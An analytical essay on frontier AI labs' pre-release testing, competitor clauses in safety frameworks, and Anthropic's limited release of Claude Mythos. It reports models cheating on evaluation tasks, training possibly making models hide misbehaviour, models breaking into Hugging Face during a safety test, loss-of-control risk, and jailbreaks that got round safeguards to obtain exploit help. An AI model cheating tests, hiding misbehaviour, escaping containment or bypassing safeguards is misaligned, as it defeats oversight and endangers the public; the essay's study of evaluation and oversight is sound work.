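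xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August, 42 days later. The company seems not to have given a public reason for the gap. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the launch that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish the results at the time.

Neither case proves that the lab tested too little, since a company can finish its tests and be slow to write them up, but customers and outside researchers had no way to check during those weeks. OpenAI, which was not trying to catch up, must also have published its GPT-4o system card after the launch, because the card describes testing that continued into late June.

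### Whether weeks are the right measure

In its response to the Financial Times, OpenAI cited automated tests and its testing of nearly final models, City AM reported. Automated tests are quick, and testers who have already studied several earlier versions may need only a few days to check the last one. Experience with similar models also helps. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated how often it would misbehave by using conversations representative of what people had asked GPT-5.2 Thinking, after removing identifying details.

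How much testers learn depends on staffing, access and earlier work as well as time. Ten people with unrestricted access for a week may learn more than two people who share a slow connection for a month. A longer window can also make the results less accurate, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, because the lab may change the model so much over 20 business days that the version tested no longer resembles the one released. METR relied on earlier work when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 would pose little risk, so it mainly had to check that the new model was a modest improvement.

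The shortcut works best when a model is far from dangerous. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of between 75 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes, and projected that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. It considered even 20 hours too low for the disasters it had in mind, so an error of an hour or two did not affect its conclusion. By June 2026 measurement had become much harder. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged the model to be short of the most dangerous level, but it relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

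METR did not attribute the cheating problem to a short testing period, and building tasks on which models can't cheat would probably take longer than any lab has yet allowed for testing. So OpenAI is right that a few more days would not fix every problem. But the same example is also a reason not to rely on automated tests, because the automated score alone would have been meaningless.

Labs could settle much of the disagreement by letting testers continue after launch and publishing the date each problem was found. If nearly all the serious findings came in the first few days, short testing periods would be defensible. GPT-4's testers recall otherwise, though their tools were worse and they were studying a new kind of system. OpenAI could also compare the rates of misbehaviour it predicted from old conversations with the rates it saw once customers had the new model. Running the same tests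 on an early version and the released one would show whether results from the first apply to the second. UK AISI found a substantial gap in ability between the early and final versions of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which suggests that they don't always.

Evaluators' experience so far suggests that longer access helps. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR could do "a more meaningful evaluation" of GPT-5 than of past models, and credited both greater access and better methods (Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*). She could not separate their effects, and the greater access included information from inside OpenAI as well as more time. It would help if labs published the number of test runs, the hours of expert work and the type of access alongside the number of days.

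### Testing during training

Some evaluators think the debate over testing time before release focuses on the wrong period. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," wrote Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, in a post that Axios quoted in July 2026. He argued that a capable model with bad aims would do damage earlier, during training or a lab's own tests. OpenAI's models had just broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test before their release, so a longer wait between that test and the launch would not have prevented the break-in.

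METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists and employees can misuse it. It compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before anyone sells a product made from them. METR recommended that AI labs forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and test it for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely. It still wanted labs to test models before release, because these tests can prevent harm by customers.

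A reassuring result from an early test soon goes out of date, because an unfinished model may do badly at a task that it will manage a month later. The lab must therefore keep testing, and each round uses chips that researchers want for training. The break-in also shows that testing can be dangerous, so a lab that tests a model earlier must also contain it earlier. Chan doubted that labs could rely on containment indefinitely, since it is hard for people to build a secure box for something much smarter than they are.

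METR has already partly moved away from tying its assessments to individual launches. Its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the next six months of development as well as the model itself, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models about 60 days before releasing them. In 2026 METR also carried out two rounds of wider risk assessment, from February to March and from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Reviews on a fixed schedule give a lab less to gain from rushing testers before a launch, because the review dates don't depend on the launch date.

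Such reviews need access to a lab's internal systems. METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that ordinary pre-release tests could not show whether training was making models behave better or just hide misbehaviour better. Embedded assessments like those in OpenAI's pilot could provide that access, though *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the approach as underdeveloped. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor's job is to check whether the company complies with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework. An annual audit like this could miss a model that a lab trains, uses internally and replaces between visits.

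## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

A lab that promises to stop when its model becomes dangerous may lose business to a lab that carries on. Several labs have therefore written competitor clauses into their safety frameworks, which tie their duties to what rivals do. Some of these clauses let a lab relax its precautions when a rival is careless, and others require it to match the precautions its rivals take.

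| Lab and date | What rivals do | What the lab promised or allowed itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2018 | A careful project comes close to success first | Stop competing and help it |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Not part of the main promise | Pause if its own safeguards are not ready |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other labs do not adopt similar measures | May not follow its own framework |
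| OpenAI, April 2025 | A lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its requirements, on conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No rival is close, or every close rival is demonstrably careful | Delay for as long as its own safeguards fall short |

### Early promises to stop

OpenAI, then a non-profit, published its Charter in 2018. It feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.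 OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and the Charter did not oblige it to publish that judgement.

Anthropic's September 2023 promise was about its own models and sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

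However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic gave this warning in a footnote. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a competitor clause six months later.

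### OpenAI's conditions, and the wording at Google and Meta

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions:

- OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
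- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The full framework adds that OpenAI will share information to back up its claim to be more protective. Under these commitments, OpenAI cannot use the clause in secret or become less protective than the rival it is reacting to. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more. It also set no date or condition for tightening the rules again if the rival improves.

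Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the framework was a weak commitment even without the clause and complained, among other things, that OpenAI had yet to work out how it would respond to the most dangerous capabilities. If so, the clause matters less than it seems, because a lab with loosely defined duties seldom needs an exception to them.

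In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. The stage-by-stage reviews it has since described assess the risk from its own model. They would still depend on competitors if OpenAI lowered the standard for passing because of a rival's conduct.

Google DeepMind's clause is broader and vaguer than OpenAI's and does not attach similar conditions. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. Whether Google followed its own framework might therefore depend on whether other organisations adopted similar safeguards.

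Meta's February 2025 framework also tied its risk threshold to what rivals' models could do. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's would not uniquely enable it, so Meta could conclude that its model was below the threshold without invoking an exception.

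### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 and dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

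The two sets of measures are similar for the less advanced dangers. If a model could help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content). It also expects these protections to meet the industry standard.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is much wider for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe, including a team backed by a powerful state or the developer's own chief executive. The argument must also cover theft, which would probably require security able to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.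 Anthropic itself promises only to complete ambitious security research, log all critical development work, study its models' behaviour, improve its internal attempts to break its safeguards and publish the results. These measures could help, but Anthropic could take them all and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

Anthropic must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months, protect staff who report breaches of the policy and commission an outside check on its procedures about once a year. It must also seek external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. Anthropic does not consider the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements, to be hard commitments.

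The policy also regulates how Anthropic may argue from its rivals' behaviour. A marginal-risk analysis compares the risk a lab adds with the risk that would exist anyway. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and partly relies on such an analysis to go ahead, it must publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how much the comparison affected its decision;
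- the benefits of continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the analysis plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one designated officer can approve it. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

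Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its safeguards match or exceed theirs. A separate promise, to adopt a rival's better safety measure if it can do so at similar cost, does not require a delay.

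Neither situation applies when several labs are close together and just one of them is careless, so the promises don't cover the kind of race in which a promise to delay would be most useful. Secrecy also weakens the promises, because Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind when other labs develop their models in secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which situation it is in.

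The question became practical on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models (filing quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic uses the same threshold to define "highly capable". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July. It can therefore be hard to agree on when the promises begin to apply.

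### Anthropic's reasons and later amendments

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace of development, and the lab that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

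Anthropic also said in its announcement that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic therefore could not make a convincing case to other labs or to governments, which it thought had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

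Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against top-priority operations by the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old promise and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The tests' ambiguity is a weak reason for relying more on comparisons with rivals. If a lab can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, it will find it even harder to judge a competitor's. The doubts about security are a better reason, because a company can't provide protection that requires a government's help, however determined it is.

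Anthropic had amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times by July 2026. The change most relevant to rivals came on 2 April, after readers asked for clarification. Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that its promises about competitors do not cover (quoted from the current version, 3.4, 2026). It called this a clarification because it had always been free to pause, but it did not commit itself to pausing.

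Other amendments loosened some requirements and tightened others. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The weapons now only have to be comparable to COVID-19 rather than far worse, but the model must be able to replace scarce world-class experts rather than just help significantly. In July, Anthropic stopped promising a complete copy of each Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees will get one, and the others will get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic cited its growth as one reason for restricting sensitive information. It also added a requirement to disclose publicly whenever it removes something from a report.

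In its October roadmap, Anthropic plans a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Rules on releasing dangerous models do not by themselves control how fast a lab develops its next model.

### When a rival's risk makes restraint pointless

All these clauses rest on the idea that one lab's restraint adds little safety if a rival's model already poses the same risk. Whether that is true depends on the type of risk.

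Suppose labs A, B and C each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If all three block dangerous requests, the chance of a disaster in a given year is 0.1%. If A stops blocking them, anyone B and C refuse can go to A, and the chance rises to 1%. If B then stops too, the chance rises by only another 0.1 percentage points, because B's model offers attackers little they can't already get from A's. If C follows, it adds the same amount.

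A lab could lose control of its own model during training. Suppose each careless lab adds 0.4 points to this risk, whatever the other labs do.

| Labs without safeguards | Yearly chance of disaster from misuse | Yearly chance of disaster from loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| A and B | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| A, B and C | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Once A has dropped its safeguards against misuse, B can truthfully claim that its own would prevent very little. For loss of control, B's safeguards are worth 0.4 points even if A has none. The marginal-risk argument therefore supports an exception for misuse but not for loss of control. Anthropic's procedure for marginal-risk analysis, however, covers all the catastrophic risks in its policy, including sabotage by its own models.

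The argument also fails for the lab with the most capable model. If B's model can help with attacks that A's can't, B is the first to offer that help without safeguards, and could add closer to 0.9 points than 0.1. This is one reason for Anthropic to keep stricter rules for when it is ahead.

When one lab uses its exception, it can trigger another lab's. Suppose B has a clause like OpenAI's, which a single careless rival can trigger, and C has one like Google's, which depends on the field as a whole. A has no framework and drops its safeguards against misuse. B confirms this, calculates that relaxing its own safeguards would add only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and relaxes them. C would have kept its safeguards if only one lab were careless, but now two of the three are, so C relaxes too. B and C have both followed their own rules, and the chance of disaster has risen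 from 1.0% to 1.2%.

The larger problem arises when a lab tries to reverse the process. If A restores its safeguards, the risk falls only from 1.2% to 1.1%, because B and C are still unguarded. Each lab can say that acting alone would cut the risk by just 0.1 points, but if all three restored their safeguards, it would fall by 1.1 points.

OpenAI's fourth condition would help here. If B had to stay more protective than A, it would keep some safeguards, and these would become valuable as soon as A reformed. The condition also can't start a race by itself. If all three labs had it and began with equal safeguards, none could relax first unless it misjudged a rival. But labs know little about each other's safeguards, so mistakes are likely. Nobody can estimate the probabilities as precisely as in the example, and a lab making its own estimate has a commercial reason to prefer a low one.

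### Whether Anthropic was right to drop its promise

Defenders of the 2026 revision doubt that Anthropic gave up much. The Anthropic insider argued that outsiders wrongly saw the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", when the company could always change it. On this view, if a pause had become very costly, Anthropic would have revised the promise at the last moment under commercial pressure, so it was more honest to revise it early and explain why. The new rules also require Anthropic to publish its argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, which it could otherwise have made in private.

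Critics can reply that even a revocable promise is hard to break, because staff, journalists and customers can all point to it. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, cites Time's report that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge for a non-binding framework, and regards the change as a sign that competition is weakening the company's founding idea. Anthropic's own experience gives the critics some support. A goal on a roadmap does not hold up a launch the way the old policy could, and the company credits that policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, because it had to have them before it could launch its models.

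The two sides disagree about what a hard requirement does when the safeguard is very difficult to achieve. The classifiers proved feasible at a reasonable cost, so we can't tell from them what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Anthropic avoided a crisis by revising its promise before it was seriously tested, but it also gave up the chance to find out whether rivals or governments would respond to a lab that actually stopped.

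Another objection is that being safer than competitors is too low a standard. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res (2026), is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. Anthropic could answer that its policy requires it to report on its advocacy whenever it relies on marginal risk, but the quality of that advocacy also matters. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

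*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month to use for safety. If so, Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead will have little effect, because it lapses when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to allow time to add new protections, and said he might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. This supports the defenders' view that Anthropic can restrain itself without a binding promise. But the company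 chose the length and conditions of the delay, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause it promised in 2023.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a safety-minded lab near the front can raise its rivals' standards, which it calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) explains how this is meant to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Good practices also attract staff. Amodei asks candidates who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

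He admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. He argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he defended the strategy in October with examples such as turning away companies controlled from China. These examples show that Anthropic made sacrifices, but the race to the top works only if rivals changed their behaviour in response.

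Safety frameworks are the best-known case. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its example worked. Dubach suggests that similar regulatory pressure might have led the labs to similar documents, and the dates partly support this. The British government had asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. DeepMind published its framework days before another summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce safety frameworks. Governments may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, so both explanations could be partly true.

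Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in autumn 2026, and OpenAI began a pilot in November. But a White House accord had also encouraged the practice, so it is again hard to separate a rival's influence from a government's.

Looser standards also spread. Anthropic's footnote about competitors appeared in October 2024, Google's clause in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April 2025. This order is as much evidence that Anthropic's exception spread as that its good example did. In the same revision, OpenAI also made testing for large-scale disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune. It removed the two lowest of its four danger levels too, though a critic conceded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that those levels arguably had no practical effect. Neither change shows that a particular rival was the cause.

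Dubach proposes comparing how fast new capabilities spread between labs with how fast safety practices do, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. The test is sensible, but a lab can copy the form of a safety practice without its substance. For example, two labs may both publish a safety framework when only one would delay a launch because of it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei was pleased that other labs had come to share Anthropic's positions, but he called for binding rules rather than relying on example alone. Anthropic had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to be open about their safety procedures. Such laws do little about competitor clauses. California requires a lab to follow its published framework but lets the lab write it, so a lab that invokes its own competitor clause still complies.

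Amodei's proposal would go further by requiring outside testing and letting the government block a release. In the three-lab example, B and C could no longer relax their safeguards just because A had, and A could not have released its unguarded model. That would hold only if the same law covered all three labs, and American law would not bind a developer in China that released its model for anyone to download.

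## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could start repairing their systems. Nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class to the public.

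### What Mythos could do and who received it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws that Mythos found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

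Mythos could also write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos produced 181 working exploits. These figures are Anthropic's own, but outsiders could check part of its account. Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD repair in the public code and found that the surrounding lines were indeed about 27 years old (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

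Anthropic named the restricted programme Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Google, a direct rival. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. These prices were four to five times what OpenAI would soon charge for GPT-5.5.

On 2 June, Anthropic offered Mythos access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which would bring the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking, reporting and repairing them was by then the slow part of the work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

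### How long the head start lasted

Attackers and defenders can use the same ability, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Any other lab could end that head start by releasing a similar model with weaker safeguards. In its June announcement, Anthropic said it expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports how both models did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. On the hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had managed 52.4%. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos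 in 3.

The two models may still have differed on other tasks. The simulated network had no defenders. OpenAI later tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Firefox and Chrome, and it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. Anthropic's Firefox experiment was probably easier, because it started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, but OpenAI's result is a reason not to assume that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos at everything.

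GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether Anthropic's forecast was right, because the forecast was published after GPT-5.5 came out and was about many companies rather than one. Counted from 2 June, the forecast period runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it has only just begun. If Second Thoughts was right that Chinese developers were about eight months behind, they would reach Mythos's April level around the start of that period.

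OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) rated the model's cyber capability as High, one level below Critical, and argued that such capabilities would spread anyway, so it was better to use them for defence. Neowin reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised security work, only to defenders of critical infrastructure. Both labs limited access to their specialist tools, and the main difference was that OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough to sell a filtered version to the public.

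The British tests give some reason to doubt that. The institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution because Mythos and GPT-5.5 had such similar results. But Anthropic may not have known on 7 April how good GPT-5.5 would be, and the fact that a rival's safeguards can be broken is a poor reason to release a second model without strong ones. After 23 April, though, holding Mythos back probably protected the public less than Anthropic had intended.

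### The general release in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It may have worded that statement cautiously, or its standard may have shifted. In the month before launch, it also moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. Outsiders in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours searching for a universal jailbreak and found none, though the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief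 test.

Anthropic also gave up some usefulness to release Fable 5 sooner. It rerouted most biology questions instead of waiting until its filters could distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). So Anthropic was in a hurry, but not necessarily because of GPT-5.5. It had already said in April that it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had the safeguards.

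Anthropic has since kept the two versions separate. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its models with fewer restrictions.

### What a month's delay costs

In an essay that Willison (2026) excerpted, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a lab recovers much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Labs are reluctant to wait because rivals keep working during a delay, which shortens this period.

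Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train. Net of running costs, it earns $500 million a month until a rival matches it and $100 million a month after that. The lab retires it a year after finishing it, regardless of when sales began. If rivals need six months to catch up, an immediate release earns 6 × $500 million + 6 × $100 million = $3.6 billion, or $1.6 billion after the training cost. If the lab waits a month, it loses one of the six months that would have earned $500 million.

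| Time until rivals catch up | Profit if released at once | Profit after a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 3 months | $0.4 billion | −$0.1 billion |

The delay costs $500 million in both cases, but it turns a profit into a loss when rivals are only three months behind. Labs with close rivals are therefore the least able to afford a delay.

The cost of waiting can be much lower if the lab is short of chips, because it would have to take chips away from its older models to sell the new one. If those chips already bring in $400 million a month, waiting a month costs only $100 million.

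Holding a model back can also slow rivals down. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation is much harder when only selected partners can use the model. If a month's delay set the rivals back by a month, the lab in the example would keep all six good months and lose only one of the later ones, worth $100 million. But Anthropic could not have slowed GPT-5.5 this way, since OpenAI must have nearly finished it by 7 April.

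Anthropic's prices have fallen, as Ball's argument predicts. It charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview in April, $50 for Fable 5 in June and $40 for Fable 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Some of this fall may come from lower running costs, which would not reduce its margins.

### Restraint, requests and orders

Ball was writing about delays that governments impose. By late June the US government was limiting access to the best models of both companies.

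| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Paying ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | Anthropic, to comply with a government order |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
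| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again | Anthropic, after the government lifted its order |

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to it or to Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

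The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. Amazon's researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, about three weeks after imposing them, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

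A forced withdrawal is probably worse for a lab than a voluntary delay of the same length, because customers have started to rely on the model. GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale throughout, although Anthropic said that model too could do what had alarmed the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases.

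OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, shared customers' names with the government and received feedback. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". But the government made its request two weeks after forcing a rival's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would be risky.

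Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces Washington's new role as a gatekeeper to Anthropic's April warning about Mythos. A lab that publicly calls its own model dangerous gives officials a reason to control the model, which could discourage other labs from being as open.

Anthropic did not object to the government having power to block releases, but Amodei wanted officials to use it only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that could make those dangers worse. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Roytburg and Nolan cite critics who warn that the informal system has no published criteria or appeals process, so officials could choose which companies may sell their models.

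### Whether holding back was costly

Holding back Mythos did not obviously reduce Anthropic's revenue. Fortune reported in November that revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. Those rates imply that it rose from roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue grew faster in the second quarter, when the public could use a Mythos-class model for only about three days, than in the third, when Fable 5 was on sale throughout.

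The figures cannot show what Anthropic would have earned if it had released Mythos in April, and it could have missed out on billions even while more than doubling its revenue. It was still selling its other models, and launched Opus 4.7 between the Mythos announcement and the release of GPT-5.5. Investors don't seem to have minded the restriction. Anthropic raised funding and filed to go public while the public was still waiting for a Mythos-class model, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*.

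The Decoder noted that critics suspected Anthropic simply lacked the chips to serve Mythos widely. Some evidence supports this. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had more capacity. Mythos Preview also cost two and a half times as much as Mythos 5, which was at least comparable in most cases. If the price reflected the cost of running the model, Anthropic had a commercial reason to wait for the cheaper one.

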